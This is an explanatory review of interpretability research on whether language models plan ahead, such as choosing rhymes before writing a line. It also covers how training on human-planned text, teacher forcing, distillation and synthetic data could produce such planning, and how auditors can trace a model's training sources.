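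*Where's the Plan?* tested both positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes at the newline predicted the coming rhyme word well in the larger models. In Gemma-3, their advantage over probes at the first word of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so activations don't always contain this kind of signal about later words.

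The patching results looked quite different. The study patched every layer at once and counted how often the output switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

No other model showed more than a 7% effect at the newline. Most of these models therefore contain usable rhyme information at the newline but barely use it, and instead read the rhyme from the last word.

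In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme shifts from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Replacing a single layer's activations works at the last word in the early layers and at the newline after the shift, where its success rate peaks at 63%. Five attention heads account for most of this transfer. Patching only the information they carry from the last word to the newline worked 57% of the time, while patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

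These percentages come from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. But the pattern is hard to dismiss because it appeared again with steering and a much larger set of lines. Maar and colleagues had also found that newline steering worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* scores the rhyme and not the words before it, so it shows only forward planning. Maar and colleagues provide evidence that the planned rhyme also shapes those earlier words in Gemma3 27B. When they steered the model at the newline, the second line led up to the new rhyme nearly as well as when they steered at the last word. The model still planned well when they blocked later words from using information from one position or the other, but it did best with both available. Together, the two studies make Gemma3 27B the strongest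 case for planning among the open models.

### Two studies of very small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promoted a later word and that, when suppressed, changed the next word, changed at least one word on the way to the later one, and removed the later word from the output. They found none. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write it. This evidence suggests the model improvised, combining cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

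The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python involves writing "x[1]". A feature for "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma after the list's name. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, so the program never specified how to sort.

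In some of the unclassified tasks, the later word already appeared in the prompt, so its feature might have reflected reading rather than planning. In others, suppressing the feature reduced the output to nonsense, which would remove the later word whether or not the model had planned it.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Six methods that act directly on activations, including steering and patching, never redirected Gemma's rhyme to the chosen word, but intervening on transcoder features could do so in both models. In one poem, suppressing the features for "-out" rhymes and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%. The intervention worked at only one position, which at first seemed to replicate the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

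However, the position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects this and adds that the newline has no causal effect in these models. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition this is not forward planning, because the rhyme word is the next token (*k* = 1), and there are no words in between for a plan to affect. The experiment shows that the features can control the next word, though they rarely did. In Gemma, the injected word reached a probability of 10% or more in only 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme.

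The failure of the other six methods is weaker evidence than it seems, for reasons Jacopin gives in an appendix. Those tests added the new rhyme without suppressing the old one, and counted a success only if the target became the single most likely word. The transcoder test suppressed the old rhyme where it could, and measured any rise in the target's probability. The tests therefore differed in procedure and scoring as well as in the tool they used. Maar and colleagues also steered rhymes in 23 models without a transcoder, so the failures don't show that planning is visible only through one.

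### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study accepts as planning and where it looked:

| Study | Models | Where interventions changed the rhyme | Words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Changed to suit the new ending |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word in all; newline mainly in two Gemma models | Made the rhyme more likely than chance |
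| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line, in larger models | Changed, with little sign of helping |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word in most; newline only in Gemma-3-27B | No test |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the rhyme | No effect |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Only just before the rhyme | None to test |

The sharpest conflict is between Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen, who both tested Qwen-3 models but came to different conclusions about backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the words before the rhyme were the only remaining clue to it, and even slight preparation could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which pushed so strongly at the end of the line that a little help from the preceding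 words could easily go unnoticed. Most of these models probably prepare late, in the "in the night" way, which would pass the first test and barely register in the second.

Gemma-2-2B's failure on the carrot line is weaker evidence against planning than it may appear. Nainani and colleagues require the next word to change, so they would miss a plan that affects only the second half of a line. Their method also can't detect a plan that has no entry in its dictionary of features. The same limitation applies to the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word. We can also learn little about a model's poetry in general from a single prompt.

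Model size explains only some of the remaining differences between models. Both the rhyming and the "a"/"an" results improve with size within a family, but Gemma2 9B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Nobody has explained what makes the Gemma models different.

The evidence for planning over most of a line is good for a few poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku and fairly good for Gemma-3-27B. For most of the other open models, it supports the weaker claim that they carry the rhyme sound forward and adjust a few words shortly before the rhyme. Current models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024, so the negative results for small models are a poor guide to what current models do.

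### Checking a new claim

Someone who reads that a model plans can ask the following questions, roughly in this order.

1. Did the researchers change the model's activations, or only read them? A probe, or a trace through a transcoder, gives them a hypothesis to test on the model itself.
2. Where did they intervene? An effect at the word that sets the rhyme may only mean that the model reads that word later, and an effect just before the planned word is ordinary next-word prediction.
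3. Did the words in between change in a way that helps? The best check so far is to remove the original clue and see whether those words still lead to the planned one.
4. What did they compare the effect with? Random features, activations from unrelated text and ordinary variation between samples all make useful baselines, and the altered output should still be coherent.
5. What counted as success? Making a word more probable, getting any word with the right sound and getting one exact word are very different achievements.
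6. If they found no planning, could their method have found it? They may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or added a new plan without suppressing the old one.
7. How many prompts did they use, and how did they choose them? A handful of selected poems can show that a model sometimes plans, but not that it usually does.

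## What predicting planned text teaches a model

A language model could pass all these checks even if it learned to plan only by predicting text written by people who plan.

### Guessing the writer's goal

Suppose a writer chooses a goal *g*, such as the last word of a line, and then chooses words that suit it. Someone reading along doesn't know the goal, but can estimate how likely each goal is from the text so far. The best prediction of the next word *w* is then

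*p*(*w* | past) = Σ *p*(*g* | past) × *p*(*w* | past, *g*),

where the sum runs over every goal the writer might have. The first factor is the probability of a goal given the text so far. The second is the probability of the word if the writer has that goal. On average, no other set of probabilities gives a lower training penalty.

Here is an invented example based on the carrot couplet. After the first line, suppose "rabbit" has a probability of 0.6 as the writer's goal and "habit" 0.4. Writers with "rabbit" in mind choose "like" as the next word half the time, and writers with "habit" in mind choose it 5% of the time. Then

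*P*(like) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32.

If the writer chooses "like", the probability that the goal is "rabbit" rises to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. A network that did not account for "rabbit" would give "like" a probability of only 0.05, and its average penalty at that position would be at least 0.37 higher. Training can remove this extra penalty by teaching the network to represent the likely goals before the line begins.

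If researchers delete "rabbit" from that representation, leaving only "habit", *P*(like) falls from 0.32 to 0.05, and the line will probably end differently too. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar change when they suppressed the "rabbit" features and the model dropped its comparison. A network that only predicts planned text would therefore show both forward and backward planning under intervention. The example also fits their finding that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, since a good predictor represents both as possible goals.

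When the model reads someone else's couplet, its representation of "rabbit" is a guess about what the poet will write. The same guess acts as a plan when the model writes the couplet, because the model then finishes the line itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) covers the general case, in which a model imitates an expert whose intentions are hidden. If the model averages over the actions an expert might take, weighted by the probability of each intention, then sampling from that average is equivalent to drawing an intention at random and acting as an expert with that intention would. A next-word predictor can therefore write like someone who chose a rhyme in advance, even though it may not settle on one until its own words have made the others unlikely.

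### Writers who improvise

An improviser writes a line without thinking about the rhyme, then looks for a rhyming word to end it. We learn nothing about how the improviser chose the earlier words by knowing the last one. A network that improvised would still give "like" a probability of 0.32 after researchers removed "rabbit".

The finished couplets may look very similar, because an improviser who has written "like a starving" also tends to end on an animal. For a single first line, the two kinds of writer could even produce exactly the same mix of couplets if the improviser wrote "like" 32% of the time and followed it with "rabbit" in 94% of those cases.

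If the first line ended in "seize it" instead of "grab it", planners would have little use for "rabbit" and would write "like" less often, while improvisers would write "like" as often as before. The early words of a line in planned verse therefore depend on which rhymes are available, and a network can learn from this dependence. Researchers could test this by training one model on planned couplets and another on improvised ones.

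### Whether networks represent hidden causes

The formula describes the best predictor's output, and a network might produce the same probabilities without representing any goals. There is some evidence that networks do represent the hidden causes of their training data, at least in simple cases.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a document stays on one subject, a model has to infer that subject to predict coherent next words. The researchers trained transformers and an older type of network on a small artificial dataset of such documents. Both then learned new tasks from examples in a prompt, which the paper attributes to the models inferring what the examples have in common.

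Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside the network. They trained transformers on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a list *η* of the probabilities of the hidden states, and after seeing a symbol *x* updates it to

*η*′ = *ηT*ₓ / (*ηT*ₓ**1**).

Here *T*ₓ is a table of the chances of producing *x* while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The step from 0.6 to 0.94 in the couplet is a simple case of this update. The researchers used linear regression to read the ideal observer's probabilities from the network's activations.

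One process studied by Shai and colleagues produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a network that doesn't retain it can't predict the third. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between an ideal observer's beliefs about the process's hidden state (*R*² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that was useful only for later predictions. The hidden states aren't anyone's goals, though, and the regression doesn't show that the network used the information it stored.

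There is also a theoretical argument that the best next-word predictor must look ahead. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that its score for a word can be written as

*q*(past, *w*) = *r*(past, *w*) + *V*(past, *w*),

where *r* is the word's immediate score and *V* summarises the scores of every possible continuation after it. A word that leads only to bad endings gets a low *V*. The proof assumes that the predictor can be any function at all. Computing *V* exactly takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a real network can only approximate it. The argument tells us what perfect prediction would require, but not how close ordinary training gets.

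### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Each position in a text has its own training penalty, but later predictions also use the activations at earlier positions. Training therefore adjusts what a network computes at the newline to help predict both the next word and later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term "pre-caching" for computing something now that will only be useful later. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that what the network computes to predict the next word also happens to be useful later.

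Let *ℓ*ⱼ be the penalty at position *j* and *θ*ᵢ the weights as the network uses them at position *i*. Ordinary training uses the gradients of *ℓ*ⱼ with respect to *θ*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models using only the terms with *j* = *i*, so training did not reward preparing for later positions.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which a network does much better if it transforms each number in advance, in case one of the next ten positions needs the result. In the hardest version, about 90% of these results were never needed. A network trained in the ordinary way still learned to prepare them, and reached a normalised loss of 0.096. A network trained myopically reached 1.10, only a little better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

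Ordinary text gave a different result. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had an average penalty of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could use only the current word scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, although pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

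Small models may still be able to plan, because the goal in planned text often helps to predict the next word. In the invented example, "rabbit" helps to predict "like", the next word, so representing it helps even a myopic model. The same is true of "accountant" and "an". Pre-caching becomes necessary when the goal has no effect on the next word, for instance if every writer would begin the line in the same way. A network trained on writers whose early words reflect their goals could satisfy the two-part definition of planning using breadcrumbs alone.

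### Teacher forcing

During pretraining, the model makes each prediction from the true text so far, regardless of what it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. If the model gives "like" a low probability, its loss increases, but its next prediction still starts from "His hunger was like", as in the original couplet. Pretraining therefore never scores the model on how well it ends a line that it began itself.

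Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan even when every training answer is planned. They gave models a shuffled list of the links in a graph with several arms spreading out from a central point. The model was also told the centre and the end point of one arm, and had to write out that arm from the centre outwards. Only the first step is hard, and the simplest way to find it is to trace the arm back from its end point.

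After the first step, each point has only one link leading outwards. Because teacher forcing reveals each correct point in turn, a network can predict the next one by looking up a single link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a network has learned the shortcut, it can learn to trace the arm backwards only from the first step, and in their experiments that wasn't enough. With *d* arms, the models found the right path about 1/*d* of the time, no better than guessing, although they had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly.

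Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories, though they did not test this. An author may invent a backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book, because the backstory will later resolve that conflict. A model could learn to write a resolution that follows from the backstory on the page without learning that the author thought of the backstory first.

Later work suggests that the problem is narrower than first feared. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-word prediction. One change is to hide or replace some of the revealed points during training, so the network can't always rely on the shortcut. Frydenlund describes the broader conjecture as "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", although these methods worked less well as the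 graphs grew.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-word training with training a network to predict several words at once. On a star with two arms, next-word training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra word reached 100% with half a million examples. A tree that branches at every point removes the shortcut, and on it next-word training improved with more data and larger models, though predicting several words at once usually worked better still. On logic puzzles that require satisfying many conditions together, accuracy rose from 10% with next-word training to 87% when the network predicted seven words at a time.

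Blondel and colleagues take failures like the one on the star as evidence that training sometimes doesn't reach the best predictor, rather than that the best predictor doesn't look ahead. The results on the tree support this. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that networks trained on path-finding with next-word prediction carry substantial information about later steps before they write anything. Couplets are probably more like the tree than the star, because each word of a line leaves many possible next words and the rhyme helps narrow them down. But the star shows that a network can fit planned text without learning to plan if the revealed words make the later ones easy to predict.

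Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also help to explain why planning in the Qwen-3 models was so limited. If a model fails to predict "an", training supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict, so the model is penalized for only one word. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it wrote itself, so a wrong "a" stays in the sentence and can spoil what follows. This may put the model under more pressure to plan, but Hanna and Ameisen haven't tested the idea.

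Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, similarly argue that teacher-forced models never learn to handle errors that build up as they write. Even a 1% chance of error per word gives an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 words. These errors would matter less if the model could recover from them, but pretraining gives it no practice at doing so.

### When a model reads its own words

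When a pretrained model starts writing, its own words affect later predictions as a poet's words did in training. After its own "like", it gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.94. This does no harm in a poem, because the model can make the prediction come true by writing "rabbit".

Ortega and colleagues describe a case where it does cause harm. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so a model trained on the expert's behaviour learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. The true chance of finding the prize is one half, but the model predicts it with certainty because it has copied the expert's confidence without having the expert's knowledge.

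Much planned text creates the same risk. Someone who writes up a proof usually knows it works before writing the first line. A model that predicts the write-up can learn to begin like a person who has a proof, then treat its own opening as evidence that a proof will follow. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to have the model treat its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about facts it hasn't observed.

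*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) suggests that a model's plans may also become firmer as it reads more of its own text. The researchers asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. They repeated this from 69 starting numbers and tested how well the activations at each comma predicted the third number after it. The activations predicted little early in the lists, but by the end they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in that number for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

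Yan and colleagues explain this with a version of the goal formula in which the hidden variable is the whole continuation. A prompt written by a person is somewhat unfamiliar to the model, so many continuations seem possible. As the model adds its own words, the text becomes more familiar and the range of likely continuations narrows. A plan that researchers read from the model early in the text may be a poor guide to what it eventually writes, because the model has since revised the plan.

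The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. Yan and colleagues only read the activations and didn't change them. They also had the models choose the most probable token every time, which can lead a model into a repeating pattern that is easy to predict without planning. In a second experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers with a known average. The researchers expected the first new number to be closer to that average when the list was the model's own output. In Llama, it was significantly closer in three of seven conditions and significantly further away in two. In Qwen, there was no significant difference.

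### How similar this is to the chess case

The confound applies to both language models and Leela's network, because planners produced at least some of the targets in each case. But Leela's search targets contain much more of the planner's work. The target for a single chess position shows how the search divided its visits among all the legal moves, including those it explored and then largely abandoned. A couplet shows only the word the writer chose at each point. It doesn't show that the writer considered "habit", or what other writers with "rabbit" in mind would have put in place of "like". To learn that "like" has a probability of 0.32, a network has to combine evidence from many similar couplets.

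The chess search also ran before every move and always aimed to win, so the network never had to infer the goal behind a move. Writers have many goals, and sometimes none beyond finishing the sentence. Even so, little text is likely to be completely unplanned. Maar and colleagues cite research showing that people use various strategies to plan what they say.

Unplanned text weakens the effect of planned text but doesn't remove it. Suppose that in the invented example only one couplet in four comes from writers who plan, and in the rest "like" has a probability of 0.10 whatever the rhyme. The best predictor would then give "like" a probability of about 0.16, and removing "rabbit" would lower it to about 0.09. If the model could infer from the context that the poet plans, the effect would be nearly as large as before. The distillation confound therefore requires only enough planned text of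 the kind that researchers later use to test the model, even if most of the training data is unplanned.

Some training data falls between finished text and chess targets. *Beyond A\** (2024) trained some transformers on the full record of a search algorithm's steps, including paths it tried and abandoned, and others on the finished plans alone. Like Leela's targets, the full record exposes much more of the search than the finished plans do. Reasoning traces written by other language models can also expose more of the search when they include false starts.

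Finished text reveals little of the writer's planning. A language model that plans is therefore better evidence than the chess network Leela of how much planning a model can recover by learning to predict a planner's output. It is no better than Leela as evidence of what training on outcomes can teach.

### Whether the confound matters

Text contains only the results of planning, so training still has to discover how to plan, but examples make the discovery much easier. When a network learns to predict a poet's couplet, training reinforces "like" at the exact position where the poet used it. Under outcome pressure, the network would have to produce "like" itself, finish the line, and then learn from a score that might not indicate which word had helped.

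Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate how large this difference can be. Suppose a task has *l* steps, each with *c* possible methods, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If training checks only the answer, it may have to search through about *cˡ* combinations. With ten methods for each of five steps, that is 100,000 combinations, whereas training that could check each step separately would have only 50 methods to test. In their experiments, reversing the answers so that each path ran from the end point back to the centre let models learn the graph task they had failed before. The reversed text showed the steps in the order a planner would naturally work them out.

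People also learn to plan partly from other people, and we don't usually conclude that their planning isn't real. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the confound to deny that language models plan. But it doesn't tell us what outcome pressure would do without a teacher, because we couldn't find that out by studying a poet who learned from other poets either.

The comparison with people does give outcome pressure some support. The first planners had no earlier planners to imitate, so something else must have produced their planning, presumably natural selection and trial and error. Selection for results can therefore produce planning in some conditions. But it did so in animals over a very long time, which helps little in predicting what a particular network would learn from a particular reward.

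Knowing how a model was trained can help researchers who have tested it on a few tasks predict how it will do on others. This is the answer to the last objection, that a model's abilities are the same wherever they came from. Training history may add little if we have already tested the model on the task that concerns us, but that is less common. A model that learned from planners should do best where the planners' goals affected the early words and where the planners knew no more than the model does. It may fail where the finished text made planning unnecessary for prediction, as in the star graph, or where the planner had information that the model lacks, as with the two boxes. A model that learned from reward is more likely to fail where success was too rare in training, or came too late, for the model to learn which of its choices had led to it.

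## Finding out what planned material a model was trained on

Developers' technical reports usually describe their training methods and the broad kinds of text they used, but developers rarely publish the text itself. An auditor can still learn a good deal by checking five possible sources of a model's planning in this order: human text, a teacher model's word probabilities, synthetic text (written by a model for training), reasoning traces, and model outputs that were already on the web.

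The auditor should first establish which version of the model the researchers tested, because training often differs within a family. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models on a teacher's outputs and the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch. Base and fine-tuned versions differ too, since developers often use a teacher during fine-tuning.

### Human text

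Developers usually describe the human-written text in their training data in a sentence or two. The Gemma team lists web documents, code and science articles as sources for Gemma 2, without giving titles or the amount of verse. The missing detail hardly matters for a study of rhyme, because the confound requires only enough planned text of the relevant kind, and trillions of words from the web will include a great many couplets. An auditor should assume that the model was trained on them unless the developer shows otherwise.

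Testing a model on new couplets doesn't show whether it learned to plan from couplets in its training data. Hanna and Ameisen had a language model write their first lines so that Qwen-3 could not recite couplets it had been trained on. *Where's the Plan?* used couplets from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released after the tested models had come out. Both precautions rule out recitation, but a model that learned to plan from old couplets can also plan new ones.

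Filtering training data probably raises the share of planned text. Google reweighted Gemma 3's data to reduce low-quality text (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to choose its training mixture (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Writing that passes such filters is more likely to have been planned, although neither team measured this.

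### A teacher's word probabilities

A student network can read ordinary text but learn to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next word. Developers usually disclose this in the pretraining section of a technical report, under the name "knowledge distillation". For Gemma 2, the student minimised

−Σ *P*ₜ(*w* | past) log *P*ₛ(*w* | past),

where the sum runs over all possible next words *w*, *P*ₜ is the teacher's probability and *P*ₛ is the student's. This has the same form as the term that trained Leela's network to choose moves, with a language model in place of the search program.

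Such targets contain much more information than the text. In the invented carrot example, a network that learns from couplets alone needs many of them to estimate that "like" has a probability of 0.32. An accurate teacher supplies that number every time, whatever word the poet chose. Both kinds of target lead to the same best prediction, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities needs far fewer couplets to reach it.

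The Gemma team measured the general benefit of distillation by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without the teacher and 67.7 with it. The team did not test whether distillation also improved planning.

Among the models in the rhyme studies, these had teachers in pretraining:

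- Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters.
- Gemma 3 in every size from 1 to 27 billion.
- Llama 3.2 with 1 or 3 billion. Meta states in its 2024 model card that they learned partly from the word probabilities of two larger Llama 3.1 models.

The Qwen team describes no teacher of this kind in Qwen3's pretraining.

The list shows a bias in the evidence, because the models that are easiest to study are especially likely to have learned from another model. Interpretability researchers often choose small open models because they take little compute to study, and developers often train small models with a teacher because it improves them with little compute.

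Developers say much less about the teacher. The Gemma team mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the largest Gemma 2 model taught the 9-billion-parameter one. Their account of Gemma 3's distillation doesn't identify the teacher. If they trained that teacher with reinforcement learning, outcome pressure could have produced planning in it, and the student could then have learned to plan from the teacher without receiving any reward. Without the teacher's training history, an auditor can't tell whether the planning originated in human writing, reward, or both.

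### What this means for Gemma-3-27B

*Where's the Plan?* found a causal newline site only in Gemma-3-27B, which was trained to match a teacher model throughout pretraining. At each position, the Gemma team sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000 according to the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student to match the teacher on those tokens. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced newline effect in Gemma-3-27B and one other open model, Gemma2 9B, which also had a teacher. The effect appeared in the base versions of both models, so it doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

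This does not weaken the evidence that Gemma-3-27B plans, because that evidence comes from changing its activations. But the result no longer supports the claim that predicting ordinary text, without a machine teacher, is enough to produce planning at the newline. The teacher may already have planned there, in which case its word probabilities throughout the line would have reflected the planned rhyme. Gemma resembles Leela more closely in this respect than most language models do, but we know that Leela's teacher planned, because it was a search program, and we don't know whether Gemma's did.

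A teacher is not enough to produce a newline site. Google trained the smaller Gemma 3 models in the same way, yet replacing their newline activations changed the rhyme in at most 1% of samples. Gemma-2-2B also had a teacher and showed no sign of planning the carrot couplet. Probe results don't consistently favour models with teachers either. Probes found extra rhyme information at the newline in every size of Gemma 3, but no clear sign of it in the small Llama models, which also had teachers.

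*Where's the Plan?* leaves open whether architecture or training makes Gemma-3-27B different. Two architectural explanations look weak. Gemma's tokenizer gives the newline its own token, while Qwen's and Llama's join it to the preceding comma, but the smaller Gemma 3 models share this feature and have no newline site. Most of Gemma 3's layers can attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, but a couplet is far shorter, so these layers can attend to the rhyme word directly. Size may matter, but Google also trained the 27-billion model on more text than the 12-billion one (14 trillion tokens against 12 trillion), so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of size.

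Gemma 2 27B would be a useful comparison for Gemma 2 9B, because it belongs to the same family but had no teacher in pretraining. Maar and colleagues' project proposal on Manifund, a research funding website, listed its base version among the models to test. Their paper reports a pronounced newline effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. If they did test Gemma 2 27B for the paper, then the 9B model, which had a teacher, showed a pronounced effect that the 27B model did not. That would be suggestive, but it is only one pair of models.

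### Synthetic text

Synthetic text contains only the words that another model chose, so each position gives a network less information than a teacher's probabilities would. However, developers can produce such text in enormous quantities. They usually disclose using it when they describe the pretraining data, and they sometimes name the model that wrote it.

The Qwen team is fairly open about what Qwen3 was trained on. Earlier Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of its 36 trillion pretraining tokens, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. If "trillions" means at least two trillion, these make up more than 5% of the total. The team also used one model to extract text from PDF-like documents and another to refine it, which produced trillions more tokens. A person may have planned such a document while a model chose some of its final wording, so an auditor can't always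 classify text as either human or synthetic.

The Qwen team doesn't give the exact amount of synthetic text or say how much of it was verse. Other public records may add little. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of a project that tracks what AI companies disclose, quotes the technical report's description of the pretraining stages.

Hanna and Ameisen's base-model test showed that choosing "an" doesn't require fine-tuning. But according to these disclosures, Qwen3's training included a great deal of machine-written text even before fine-tuning, so the test doesn't distinguish between what the models learned from people and what they learned from Qwen2.5.

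The kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. Qwen3 learned from a vast amount of it and still showed little planning in couplets, which isn't very surprising if most of it was textbooks and code. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan for particular tasks, so an auditor should look for synthetic examples close to the tested task rather than rely on the total across all subjects.

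### Reasoning traces

Reasoning traces can show planning much more openly than finished work does. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek argues that human-written answers used for fine-tuning often leave out reflection and checking. A trace may include these steps.

Traces can enter training at several stages, and developers use different names for these stages. In pretraining, an auditor should look for a late phase with a more selective mixture of data, which may be called a "reasoning stage", "mid-training" or a "cooldown". Qwen3's reasoning stage used about 5 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. The Qwen team doesn't specify how much of the reasoning data was traces, or who wrote them.

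Developers often call the first set of fine-tuning traces "cold-start" data, because it gives a model examples to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. The Qwen team used long traces this way for its larger models, and trained the smaller ones from the larger ones by two methods. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each word.

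On-policy distillation trains a student model on text the student generated, with a teacher model supplying a target at every step. Planning that a model learns this way is therefore subject to the confound, even though the method avoids the main weakness of teacher forcing. The method is easy to mistake for outcome pressure because the student has to continue from its own mistakes. The Gemma team also used on-policy distillation when fine-tuning Gemma 2.

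The Qwen team reports that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for its small models and was more efficient. Other developers of small models have the same reason to choose it. When a small model writes out careful plans, an auditor should therefore first suspect that it learned to do so from a teacher model.

### Model outputs from the web

Even a developer that adds no synthetic text can train on a lot of machine-written material, because people post model outputs online. Few developers discuss this, and none can measure it exactly, since web pages seldom show which passages a model wrote.

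DeepSeek describes the problem unusually clearly for DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company used only ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but found that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such answers during the cooldown, when it again used only material collected from the web.

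DeepSeek also concludes that the base model saw "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". It infers this from the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining set, but does not report how many traces there were. Many of them may be worked solutions written by people, but this makes little difference to the confound because people also plan when they write solutions.

These statements affect how we should read the company's best-known experiment, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from this base model with rewards for correct answers and formatting, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The reward stage contained no demonstrations, but the base model had already been trained on many. DeepSeek says this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. Science News' *A look under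 the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* raises the same caveat about outputs from other companies' models. DeepSeek did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The audit should also cover the pretraining objective. DeepSeek-V3 used multi-token prediction, which helped networks learn to plan in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Multi-token prediction is still prediction pressure, but anyone comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a model trained by ordinary next-word prediction would have to account for the difference in objective as well as the data.

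When a developer gives no information about machine-written web text in a model's training data, an auditor can use the date of the newest data to rule out any outputs produced later. This makes older base models useful controls. For a recent model, an auditor should assume some exposure to such text. In 2025, DeepSeek publicly released R1 and several smaller models distilled from it, so anyone has since been able to produce and post their reasoning traces.

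### Clues in the finished model

If the documents leave gaps, researchers can look in the model itself for signs of what it was trained on. The simplest sign is that the model claims to be another company's assistant. This suggests that its training data included that assistant's outputs, though the developer may have collected them from the web unknowingly. The absence of such claims is only weak evidence that the data contained no such outputs, because developers filter these claims out of training data. The Gemma team removed "mistaken self-identification data" from the fine-tuning sets for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

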